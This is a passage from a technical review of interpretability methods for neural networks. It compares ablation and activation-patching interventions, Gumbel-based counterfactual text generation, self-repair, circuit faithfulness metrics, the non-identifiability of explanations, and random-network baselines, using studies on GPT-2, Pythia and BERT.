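where $\ell_t(w)$ is the logit of token $w$ at step $t$ and $u_t(w)$ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution, drawn separately for every token at every step. Picking the token with the highest total gives each token exactly the probability that the model assigned to it. Once the noise $u$ is fixed, the entire text follows from the network.

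Suppose "Mary" has a logit of 2 and noise of 0.1, and "John" has a logit of 1 and noise of 0.6. The totals are 2.1 and 1.6, so the model writes "Mary". If an ablation lowers the logit of "Mary" to 1.2 and the noise stays the same, the totals are 1.3 and 1.6, and the model writes "John". The ablation must be responsible, because nothing else changed.

Researchers who generate the text themselves can save the noise. To produce altered versions of student writing, *Gumbel Machine* (2026) records the noise, puts a different target score in the prompt, and replays the noise so that the new text stays close to the original. If nobody saved the noise, abduction requires inferring it. Ravfogel and colleagues do this by sampling from the noise values that would have produced the observed text. At each step they draw a total (logit plus noise) for the observed token, draw lower totals for all the others,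 and subtract the logits to get the noise. Many noise values fit the same text, so this gives a range of possible counterfactual texts.

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects of common interventions. One of these was MEMIT, a technique for editing facts in a model's weights, which they used to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome in GPT2-XL. They had the original model continue 500 openings taken from random Wikipedia sentences, inferred the noise behind each continuation, and used that noise to regenerate the continuation with the edited model. Hardly any of these texts should have involved the Louvre, so a perfectly targeted edit would have left them almost unchanged. The regenerated texts differed from the originals by an edit distance of 10–15% for this edit and a similar one that moved koalas to New Zealand, which were the most precise interventions they tested.

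They also regenerated 75 texts that placed the Louvre in Paris. The museum moved to Rome in 54.6% of them and stayed in Paris in the rest. Other details changed along with the city. In one text, the museum's founding date went from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope. Fresh samples from the edited model would show how often it mentions Rome, but not how the edit would have changed a particular sentence.

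These results depend partly on the choice of Gumbel noise. A program could also sample by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 among the tokens and picking a random point. Suppose "Mary" has the stretch from 0 to 0.5, "John" from 0.5 to 0.8, and "the" from 0.8 to 1. If the point is 0.55, the model outputs "John". Suppose an intervention then lowers only the logit of "the", so that its probability drops to 0.06 while "Mary" rises to 0.59 and "John" to 0.35. The same point now falls in the stretch for "Mary", which becomes the counterfactual output. With Gumbel noise, the totals of logit and noise for "Mary" and "John" would not have changed, so the model would have output "John" again.

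Both samplers give every token the same probability, before and after the intervention, so researchers can't distinguish them by any experiment on those probabilities. As in the drug example, the difference lies in a hidden mechanism, here the sampler's. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that there are several natural ways to model the sampling. They defend theirs by noting that psychologists and economists have long used the same family of models to describe choices. Their model is a reasonable default for text of unknown origin, but researchers who have the sampling program can do better by rerunning it with the same random seed. The problem doesn't arise in the many circuit studies that measure logits.

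### Concepts that are not activations

Most interpretability claims are about concepts that people recognise, rather than activations. For example, a researcher might ask whether the model would still have refused if it hadn't represented the request as harmful, but no variable in the network is labelled "harmful". Geiger and colleagues observe that in one obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since its weights and functions account for everything it does. We still lack a description in terms that people understand, and each concept in such a description may be spread across many neurons that also serve other concepts.

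To rerun the prompt without "harmfulness", the researcher has to decide which activations to change and what to change them to. One researcher might remove a direction that a probe found, while another might copy in activations from a harmless request on the same topic. Each rerun shows exactly what the model does after that change, but the model might refuse in one and comply in the other. Researchers can't tell from the reruns alone which result shows what the model would do without "harmfulness". They also need an account of how activations correspond to the concept, which they can propose and test using causal abstraction.

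Joshi and colleagues' pessimism is much better founded for concepts such as harmfulness or sentiment than for single activations. They acknowledge that structural models can clarify when a counterfactual is well defined, given explicit assumptions about abstraction. Those assumptions are trivial for activations, which are already variables in the network, but for harmfulness or sentiment the argument depends mostly on them.

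A concept may also lie outside the network, such as a film reviewer's mood. If the reviewer had been in a better mood, would the model have classified the review as positive? The reviewer would have chosen different words, and we would have to infer which ones from what was in the reviewer's mind at the time. A researcher can rerun the model on any rewritten review, but can't return the reviewer to the same situation in a better mood to see what they would write, so this question is as hard as the one about the patient.

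### Prompts that nobody has run

Joshi and colleagues specify "the same prompt" in their paper's abstract, which matches Pearl's definition of a counterfactual, but the conference version of the abstract equates counterfactuals with predictions on unseen examples. A counterfactual is $y_{h \leftarrow h'}(x_0)$, the output for the same prompt after an activation is changed. A prediction for an unseen example is $y(x_1)$, the output for a new prompt with no intervention on the network.

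A researcher can know how well a model will do on new inputs without knowing what would happen if its activations were changed, and vice versa. If a model answers 99% of a large random sample of prompts correctly, we can expect it to do about as well on further prompts from the same source, even if we know nothing about its activations. Rerunning the model with changed activations shows what the change does, but only for the prompt tested. In their jailbreak example, Joshi and colleagues list generalisation to other inputs among the claims that such a result doesn't support.

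A counterfactual claim is hard to test when the mechanism or the noise is hidden, but a researcher with full access to a network may face neither obstacle. The researcher can also check a prediction about any new prompt by running it, but there are far too many possible prompts to run them all. Whether an effect found on some prompts carries over to others is the problem of transport, and the answer depends on how the two sets of prompts differ.

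## Choosing the intervention: what ablation and patching each measure

To rerun a network without one of its components, a researcher has to replace that component's output with some value. The choice of value changes what the experiment measures, so two papers that both report "ablating head 9.9" may describe quite different experiments.

Let $h(x)$ be a component's output on prompt $x$, and let $y_{h \leftarrow a}(x)$ be the network's output on that prompt when the researcher sets the component's output to $a$. In the table below, $x$ is an ordinary ("clean") prompt, $x'$ is its paired ("corrupted") prompt, $p$ is the distribution of prompts, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that measures how far the changed output is from the original.

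| Intervention | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $y_{h \leftarrow 0}(x)$ | What happens if the component contributes nothing? |
| Mean ablation | $y_{h \leftarrow \bar h}(x)$, with $\bar h = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}[h(z)]$ | What happens if it contributes its average value on every prompt? |
| Resample ablation | $y_{h \leftarrow h(z)}(x)$, with $z$ drawn at random from $p$ | What happens if it contributes its value from an unrelated prompt? |
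| Optimal ablation | $y_{h \leftarrow a^*}(x)$, with $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,\mathcal{L}\big(y_{h \leftarrow a}(x), y(x)\big)$ | How well can the model do if the component contributes the best possible constant? |
| Noising (corrupted value into clean run) | $y_{h \leftarrow h(x')}(x)$ | Does the corrupted value break the behaviour? |
| Denoising (clean value into corrupted run) | $y_{h \leftarrow h(x)}(x')$ | Does the clean value restore the behaviour? |
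| Path patching from A to B | $y_{B \leftarrow \tilde b}(x)$, where $\tilde b$ is B's output on $x$ when only its input from A comes from $x'$ | Does A affect the output by way of B? |

Noising and denoising are the two directions of activation patching. Researchers usually average the results of all these interventions over many prompts.

A paired prompt lets the researcher choose which information to change. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, and patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence shows where it handles the language. In either case, patching won't identify components that respond the same way to both prompts in the pair.

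When component A affects the output and component B reads from A, A might work only through B, or it might act on the output directly while B boosts or cancels its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an ordinary patch on A can't distinguish these cases. Path patching can, because it changes A's influence only along chosen routes. A patch on the direct path from A to the output has an effect only if A acts directly.

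### Five replacements for one component

Suppose a component outputs 5 plus a signal, which is +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the rest. The network adds the component's output to its final output, and we measure the damage from an intervention as the average squared change in that final output. We pair each prompt with one that has the opposite signal.

| Intervention | Replacement value | Change in output | Damage |
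|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −6 or −4 | 26 |
| Mean ablation | 5 | −1 or +1 | 1 |
| Resample ablation | 6 or 4 at random | 0 half the time, otherwise −2 or +2 | 2 |
| Optimal ablation | 5 | −1 or +1 | 1 |
| Noising | 4 in place of 6, or 6 in place of 4 | −2 or +2 | 4 |

Zero ablation removes both the constant and the signal. The constant accounts for 25 of the 26 points, so zero ablation greatly exaggerates how much this component conveys about the prompt. The constant may still be important, since later layers trained on inputs near 5 could work badly without it. Mean ablation removes only the signal. Resampling and noising keep the constant but can insert the wrong signal, which does more damage than having no signal.

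Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, make the general argument. Any replacement that ignores the prompt removes everything the component conveys about it, so if one such replacement does more damage than another, lost information can't explain the difference. They call the excess damage "spoofing". It occurs when the replacement makes the model treat the prompt like a different prompt, or conflicts with information from the remaining components. Optimal ablation minimises spoofing by searching for the constant that does the least damage, usually by gradient descent starting from the mean. In the example above, the best constant is the mean itself. If the network squared the component's output before adding it, the best constant would be $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1, because the squared outputs, 36 and 16, average 26.

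Li and Janson compared these methods on the indirect-object task, ablating each attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small separately. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. Zero ablation therefore made the median component look about nine times as important as optimal ablation did. The ranking of components also depended on the method. Its rank correlation with the ranking from noising was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

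### Sufficiency and necessity

Noising tests whether a component's clean value is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests are not symmetric, using the example of a component C that reads from two others, A and B. All three are on for the clean prompt and off for the corrupted one. In an OR circuit, C is on if at least one of A and B is on, while in an AND circuit, C is on only if both are.

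| Patch | OR circuit | AND circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Noise A alone | C stays on, so A looks unnecessary | C goes off, so A looks necessary |
| Noise A and B | C goes off | C goes off |
| Denoise A alone | C comes on, so A looks sufficient | C stays off, so A looks insufficient |
| Denoise A and B | C comes on | C comes on |

Patching B alone gives the same results as patching A alone. A researcher who patches one component at a time will therefore miss both inputs of an OR circuit if they use only noising, and both inputs of an AND circuit if they use only denoising.

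Denoising can show that a component is sufficient to restore an answer even when the model needs other components to produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because the neuron's clean value already includes the information the head copied. Without patching, the model still needs the head to produce that value.

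The labels can cause confusion. A figure caption in the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) pairs noising with sufficiency and OR circuits, although noising one input of an OR circuit does not change its output. Papers are easier to follow if they state which run supplied the values and which run received them.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive a formula for the gap between the two directions. Let $N$ be the fall in the output when a researcher noises a component, and $D$ the rise when they denoise it. Then

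$$N = D + I, \qquad I = y(x) - y_{h \leftarrow h(x')}(x) - y_{h \leftarrow h(x)}(x') + y(x')$$

where $I$, the interaction, is the extent to which the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. For component A in the OR circuit, $N = 0$, $D = 1$ and $I = -1$. In the AND circuit, $N = 1$, $D = 0$ and $I = +1$.

The interaction can be large in a real model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 indirect-object prompts, each paired with a prompt that used three unrelated names. Denoising head 9.9, a name mover, raised the logit difference by 2.575, the most of any head. Noising it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which put it twelfth. All nine duplicate token, previous token and induction heads were among the top 26 under noising, but only one was under denoising, because these heads contribute very little unless other heads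 are also working from the clean prompt.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction shrinks as the two prompts' activations become more alike and vanishes if the later layers respond linearly. When the paired prompts only swapped the two names, noising and denoising ranked the heads in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.919. With three-name prompts, the correlation was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

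Using a close pair of prompts makes noising and denoising agree, but it can also hide part of the circuit. With swapped names, a noising search would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26. With three-name prompts, which remove the repetition that induction heads detect, one of the four, head 5.5, ranks second under noising.

### Self-repair and redundant causes

Later components often compensate for an ablation, which makes the ablated component look less important than it was. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study by McGrath and colleagues in which this self-repair, known as the Hydra effect, restored about 70% of what an ablation removed. At that rate, ablating a component that normally adds 1 to a logit would lower the logit by only 0.3. Self-repair can hide an even larger share of the effect, as it did when Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers.

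The eight heads called "backup name movers" behave quite differently from one another. Wang and colleagues, who coined the term, found that four of them act much like name movers. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues retested these four, ablating the name movers left the effects of three about the same and increased the effect of the fourth, head 10.6, by only 0.10. Some of the other four changed more after the ablation. Head 10.2's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

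Ablating a circuit can also change the effect of the heads outside it. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by about 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit added 1.44 to the logit difference while the circuit was intact, but shifted it by 1.08 towards the wrong name once the circuit was ablated. A faithfulness test can't reveal this reversal, because it ablates those heads only while the circuit is intact.

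A dormant backup does little in the intact model, so an ordinary search can't distinguish it from an irrelevant component. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) remove a set of known components, then look for others whose ablation does more damage than it did in the intact model. Their method recovered the known backups in the indirect-object circuit, and they tested it on eight models outside the GPT-2 family. The method works only if the researcher already knows which components to remove first.

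Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces such problems to the counterfactual theory of causation that these experiments assume. On this theory, developed by the philosopher David Lewis, one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without the other. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at once. If either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, the breakage depends on neither, and removing one rock at a time would suggest that neither was a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she had not thrown hers. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as examples of preemption.

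Preemption is easier to detect than overdetermination because the hidden cause has an effect once the researcher removes the known one. With overdetermination, removing either cause alone has no effect, and a network has far too many sets of components to test them all. Mueller recommends injecting a component's active value where it is normally inactive, as well as ablating it where it is active. Denoising performs this kind of injection using paired prompts, and it finds both inputs of the OR circuit.

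He also warns that C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. A circuit search that keeps only components with an effect on the final output can therefore miss earlier steps.

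Mueller shows this with a circuit that continues numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. The published circuit had a layer 3 feature for "the next item in a sequence", with nothing leading into it. He repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. This revealed earlier features that detect individual numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

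Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components that do the same job usually add to one another's effects, so removing any one of them still makes a measurable difference. Partial overdetermination could explain why head 9.9 has a large denoising effect and a small noising effect, but so could other relationships between heads. Mueller still recommends counterfactual tests, but with more varied interventions and data.

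### When patching and ablation disagree without self-repair

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching and ablation can give different verdicts on a component even if nothing compensates for its loss. In his idealised network, several components, which he calls carriers, each add a term to a score:

$$s(x) = s_0(x) + \sum_i \beta_i\,\alpha_i(x)$$

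Here $\alpha_i(x)$ is the activation of carrier $i$ on prompt $x$, $\beta_i$ is its fixed weight in the score, and $s_0$ is the rest of the score. The network gives one answer if the score is positive and another if it is negative.

Suppose the score is positive on prompt $x_A$ and negative on $x_B$. Patching carrier $i$ from $x_A$ into the run on $x_B$ changes the score by $\beta_i[\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)]$. Ablating it changes the score by $-\beta_i\alpha_i(x_B)$. Patching measures the contrast between the two prompts, and ablation measures the carrier's level on one of them. The size of one doesn't bound the size of the other. For example, a component that outputs 4 on one prompt and 6 on the other has a contrast of only 2.

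Patching can have a larger effect than ablation. Suppose two carriers each contribute 1 on $x_A$ and −0.5 on $x_B$, and nothing else affects the score, so the scores are 2 and −1. Patching either carrier from $x_A$ into the run on $x_B$ raises the score from −1 to 0.5, which flips the answer. Ablating either one raises it only to −0.5, which doesn't. A researcher would conclude from patching that each carrier is sufficient to flip the answer, and from ablation that neither is necessary for the answer on $x_B$.

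Khemais attributes this disagreement to redundancy, but it can arise with a single carrier. If one carrier makes the same contributions as before and the rest of the network adds −0.5, the scores are 0.5 and −1. Patching the carrier still flips the answer on $x_B$, because it changes the carrier's contribution from −0.5 to 1 and so raises the score to 0.5. Ablating the carrier still doesn't flip the answer, because it changes the contribution only to 0, which leaves the score at −0.5.

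His ablations remove directions from the network's weights. He proves that removing a direction from a single component's output weights gives exactly the same result as removing it from that component's activation, so in the single-component case, ablating weights instead of activations doesn't explain the disagreement either.

The theorem assumes a linear score and carriers that don't affect one another. Real transformers violate the second assumption because an MLP's input includes the output of the attention heads in its layer. Khemais derives the exact error for a head and the MLP in its layer. He also tested the idealised model on five small transformers trained on an artificial recall task. Over 39 ablations, the idealised model's predictions tended to get worse as the interaction between components grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The first 14 ablations showed an apparent clear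 threshold beyond which the predictions failed, but it didn't hold for the other 25.

In another network trained on this task, patching and ablation disagreed. Patching the output of the first-layer MLP flipped the answer on 85% of prompts, while ablating it left 57% of answers correct. The disagreement is milder than in the two-carrier example, because ablation still made the other 43% wrong. Khemais leaves tests on a pretrained language model to a companion paper.

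### Faithfulness scores and places to edit

The choice of ablation also affects a whole circuit's faithfulness score. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that these scores were highly sensitive to apparently insignificant changes in the ablation. They concluded that the ablation partly determines the task a circuit has to perform. For example, Wang and colleagues replaced the other heads' outputs with averages that preserve the sentence's grammar, so their circuit didn't have to supply it. If they had used zeros instead, the circuit might have had to supply the grammar itself.

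Later measurements give an idea of how much the choice of ablation can change a score. Using averages over three-name prompts, Wang and colleagues found a gap of 0.46 between the full model's logit difference and the circuit's. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used values from individual three-name prompts instead and found a gap of 1.44. If the full model's average logit difference was about 3.56 in both studies, the circuit's faithfulness would fall from 87% to about 60%. The ablation may not account for the whole drop, since the two studies used different samples of prompts and may have differed in other details.

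A circuit's apparent accuracy also depends on which connections researchers keep during the test. Some keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit, while others keep only the connections that the search selected. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that the first rule raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points, and that quite different circuits could do the same job.

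Some conclusions hold when the ablation method changes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used zero ablation to study circuits for six tasks in five language models, then repeated the experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. Because removing any part of a network tends to do some harm, they compared each circuit to a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs.

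Researchers have often hoped that finding the components behind a behaviour would show them where to edit the model. Causal tracing, a common method for finding them, adds random noise to the model's representation of the words in a prompt, then restores clean activations to see which ones bring back the right answer. Mueller cites Hase et al. (2023), who found that the locations such methods pick out are not the best places to edit. He suggests this may be partly because the methods miss some causes.

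Khemais's theorem shows that restoring an activation and changing the weights can lead to different conclusions about the same component, although his edits delete information rather than rewrite facts. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole heads and MLPs were hardly specific to their tasks. For circuits found with one standard method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. Editing such a circuit would probably affect other tasks too. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific.

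### Activations that no prompt produces

An intervention can put a network into a state that it never enters by itself. The rerun still shows what the network does in that state, but this may differ from how the network normally produces the behaviour.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) cites an argument by Chan and colleagues that zero and mean ablation both move activations too far from values that actually occur. Mueller repeats an example from Neel Nanda in which two neurons' activations always lie on a circle. Their mean is the circle's centre, which no prompt produces. The constant that optimal ablation finds may never occur naturally either.

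Values from another prompt are more realistic, but the researcher inserts them among activations from a different run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this can also produce unnatural states. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but a patch that takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates.

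Grant and colleagues tested three common methods and found that all of them moved activations away from their natural distribution. One method swaps learned directions between prompts, another replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and the third, mean-difference patching, adds the difference between two classes' average activations.

Such a shift is harmless to many claims if later layers ignore it. In other cases it can activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. They construct a small network with three hidden units, which labels an input as class A if the units' total is above zero. One class-A input turns on unit 1 and the other turns on unit 2, while the two class-B inputs turn on no units. Adding the mean difference between the classes makes the network label both class-B inputs as A. However, one of them gets that label by turning on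 unit 3, which stays off for every natural input, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that the researcher has found how the network separates the classes.

As a check, Grant and colleagues move the patched activation to the nearest point in the region spanned by natural class-A activations. The network then no longer labels the input as A, and they conclude that the original effect came from the unnatural activation. However, the nearest point in this example is halfway between the two class-A activations, which is another state that no input produces. The check may therefore show only that the network responds differently to two unnatural states.

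They also propose a correction for distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions in the activations to swap between prompts. They add a penalty to its training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$$

The first term is low when a swap changes the output as a proposed algorithm predicts. The second, the counterfactual latent loss, compares the activation after the swap with an average of natural activations from prompts where the algorithm's variables already have the values the swap should produce. The constant $\epsilon$ sets the strength of this penalty.

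In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. On synthetic data, Grant and colleagues compared ordinary training with training on a modified penalty alone. The distance between the swapped and natural distributions was 0.032 with ordinary training and 0.007 with the penalty, and accuracy was above 99% in both cases. The directions learned with the penalty also worked better on classes outside the training data.

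Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller shift can still activate a hidden pathway, and they have no general method for telling harmful shifts from harmless ones. The penalty also requires a proposed algorithm and a set of directions to train, so it doesn't help with zero or mean ablation. For any intervention, Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the activations moved and testing in several contexts, because a patch that seems harmless on some prompts can change the answer on others.

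### From the question to the intervention

Reports of these experiments should state the replacement value, the prompts it came from and the run that received it. The choice of method can also affect whether a finding appears to hold on new prompts.

| Question | Intervention | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Does the behaviour break without this component's clean value? | Noising with a paired prompt | Misses redundant components, and finds only those that respond differently to the two prompts |
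| Does this component's clean value bring the behaviour back? | Denoising with a paired prompt | Misses components that work only together, and a late component can get credit for earlier work |
| How much does the model rely on what the component conveys about the prompt? | Optimal ablation, or mean ablation as a cheaper substitute | Self-repair can hide the effect, and the constant may never occur naturally |
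| Does the model need the component's output at all, including any constant part? | Zero ablation | Can move activations far outside their normal range |
| Does A act through B or directly on the output? | Path patching | Covers only the paths that the researcher chose |
| Do other components take over when this one fails? | Ablate the component, then measure the others again | There are too many combinations to try them all |
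| Where should someone edit the weights? | Make the edit, then test it on the target behaviour and on unrelated tasks | The components that patching picks out may not be the best places to edit |

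## Ruling out rival explanations that pass the same tests

Even the right intervention for a question can produce a result that several explanations would have predicted. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings and weighing them won't reveal which one it is, but testing them with a magnet will.

Explanations that the available tests can't distinguish form an equivalence class. A quantity is identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has the same value under every explanation in a class and different values under explanations in different classes. Measuring it then shows which class contains the true explanation, but not which explanation in that class is true.

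*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a more formal version. Let $e$ be a candidate explanation, and let $q$ be a question about the network, such as what it would output if some activation were zero. The explanation's expected error is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q))\big]$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of questions that the researcher cares about, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's true answer, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore. If several candidates answer every question perfectly, asking more questions may separate them. Asking fewer never will.

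### Different features with the same reconstruction error

An autoencoder turns an activation $a$ into hidden coordinates with an encoder $E$, then rebuilds the activation with a decoder $G$. Suppose both are matrices and training minimises only the reconstruction error. Take any invertible matrix $L$, and replace the encoder with $L^{-1}E$ and the decoder with $GL$. The rebuilt activation is

$$(GL)(L^{-1}E)\,a = GE\,a$$

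which is the same as before for every input. The hidden coordinates are different, but the reconstruction error is identical, so no amount of data will favour one set over the other.

For example, suppose the first autoencoder has one coordinate for sentiment, $s$, and one for topic, $t$. A second autoencoder could use $u = s + t$ and $v = s - t$ instead, and recover the originals as $s = (u+v)/2$ and $t = (u-v)/2$. A researcher who mistakes $u$ for sentiment and raises it by 1 will raise both sentiment and topic by 1/2.

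Sparse autoencoders also penalise active features, which narrows the choice. A text that differs from neutral only in sentiment has coordinates (1, 0) in the first system and (1, 1) in the second, so a penalty on the number of active coordinates favours the first. But a text with both properties has coordinates (1, 1) in the first system and (2, 0) in the second, so the penalty favours the second. The features that a sparse autoencoder learns therefore depend on which combinations of properties are common in its training data.

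Lin and Liu cite evidence from Leask and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one, perhaps just because the larger one had room for more. But Leask and colleagues also found that they could break features down into combinations of others, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that each feature is a basic unit of the model's computation.

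### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Nobody can list every possible explanation of a language model, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) used networks small enough for a nearly exhaustive search. Their first network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

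To explain this network, researchers have to identify which logic gates it uses and where they are. Méloux and colleagues tried two approaches. In one, they looked for a circuit first and then interpreted its neurons. In the other, they started with an algorithm and looked for a place in the network that matched it.

| What they searched for | Standard for passing | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
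| Circuits | With the rest of the network removed, the circuit still gives every right answer | 85 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | Each neuron's activation, divided into 0 and 1, matches a logic gate applied to the neurons that feed it | 45,543 (about 536 per circuit) |
| Places that match either of two algorithms | Swapping values between inputs always changes the output as the algorithm predicts | 159, including some for each algorithm |

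There are so many interpretations partly because an activation is a continuous number, and the researcher chooses the cut-off that divides it into 0 and 1. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in a similar network. In that circuit, one first-layer neuron is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are. The neuron computes "not both" with a cut-off near 0 and "neither" with a cut-off of 0.32.

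The 24 interpretations use only six sets of cut-offs, with four ways of naming the gates for each set. Within a set, all four give every neuron the same value on every input. For instance, one second-layer neuron could be labelled as the OR of two earlier neurons or as a copy of the first. These labels disagree only when the first neuron is 0 and the second is 1. No input produces that state, because the first neuron computes "not both" and the second computes "neither", so whenever the second is 1, the first is too. A researcher could tell the labels apart only by forcing the neurons into that state.

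Other disagreements are more serious. A neuron can't be both inside and outside the one circuit responsible for a behaviour, and the two algorithms that matched the network reach the answer by different steps.

Méloux and colleagues then repeated the searches on many networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. Excluding networks where the search found nothing, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, and the median number of places matching an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one matching place. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

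These tests are easy to pass in some respects. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from a little added noise, and a circuit passes if it gives the right answers by itself, even if it doesn't account for what the removed neurons were doing. Tests with more inputs, graded outputs or more interventions would presumably reject many of the explanations that passed. But the researchers left out many of the denser circuits to keep the search manageable, and they never considered interpretations that spread one gate over several neurons, so the full number of passing explanations is higher than the number they report.

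It is also unclear how much this tells us about language models. Méloux and colleagues tried one larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. The whole network has at least that many if the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, but the researchers didn't establish that they do. The network is also tiny compared with GPT-2. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why it would.

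### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A random network has learned nothing, so an explanation of what it has learned must be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, from the same research group, takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis tested many regions of the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some regions appeared by chance to respond to the emotions in the photographs.

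The paper proposes a similar check for interpretability. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to many copies with random weights, then computes

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random networks that score at least as well}\}}{B + 1}$$

where $B$ is the number of random networks. If 7 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, $\hat p$ is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is usually too high to count as a discovery.

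*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes on BERT, an older language model. The researchers trained a linear probe on each layer to classify 1,000 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, then did the same for 100 random versions of the model. The probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random versions. The later layers came closer to a distinguishable difference.

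They also trained probes to recognise parts of speech, using 500 sentences. Here the middle layers did beat the random networks, but by much less than they beat always guessing the most common label.

A probe can find sentiment in a random network, probably because random weights still give each word its own consistent pattern of activations. The probe can learn which patterns go with words like "wonderful" and "boring", even if the network has learned nothing about sentiment. The probe's result is evidence that sentiment is linearly decodable, but it is only weak evidence that the network learned sentiment in training. If the claim is about what the model has learned, the 92% probe at layer 12 should be compared with a probe on a random network rather than with the 50% expected from guessing.

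Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They used the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on activations from 100 million tokens of text. They did this for the trained models and for three kinds of random model:

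- models with all their weights replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread
- models with random weights except for the parts that convert tokens to vectors and back
- models as they were before training began

As a control, they also gave each token in the trained models a new random vector every time it appeared.

Heap and colleagues scored a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read passages that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. The model then used that description to judge whether the feature was active on the tokens marked in a passage. Features that people would find easy to describe should score well on this test.

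The random models scored about as well as the trained ones in many settings, especially the larger models, while the control scored close to chance. The control removed the link between a word and its vector, which suggests that much of the score comes from features that detect particular words.

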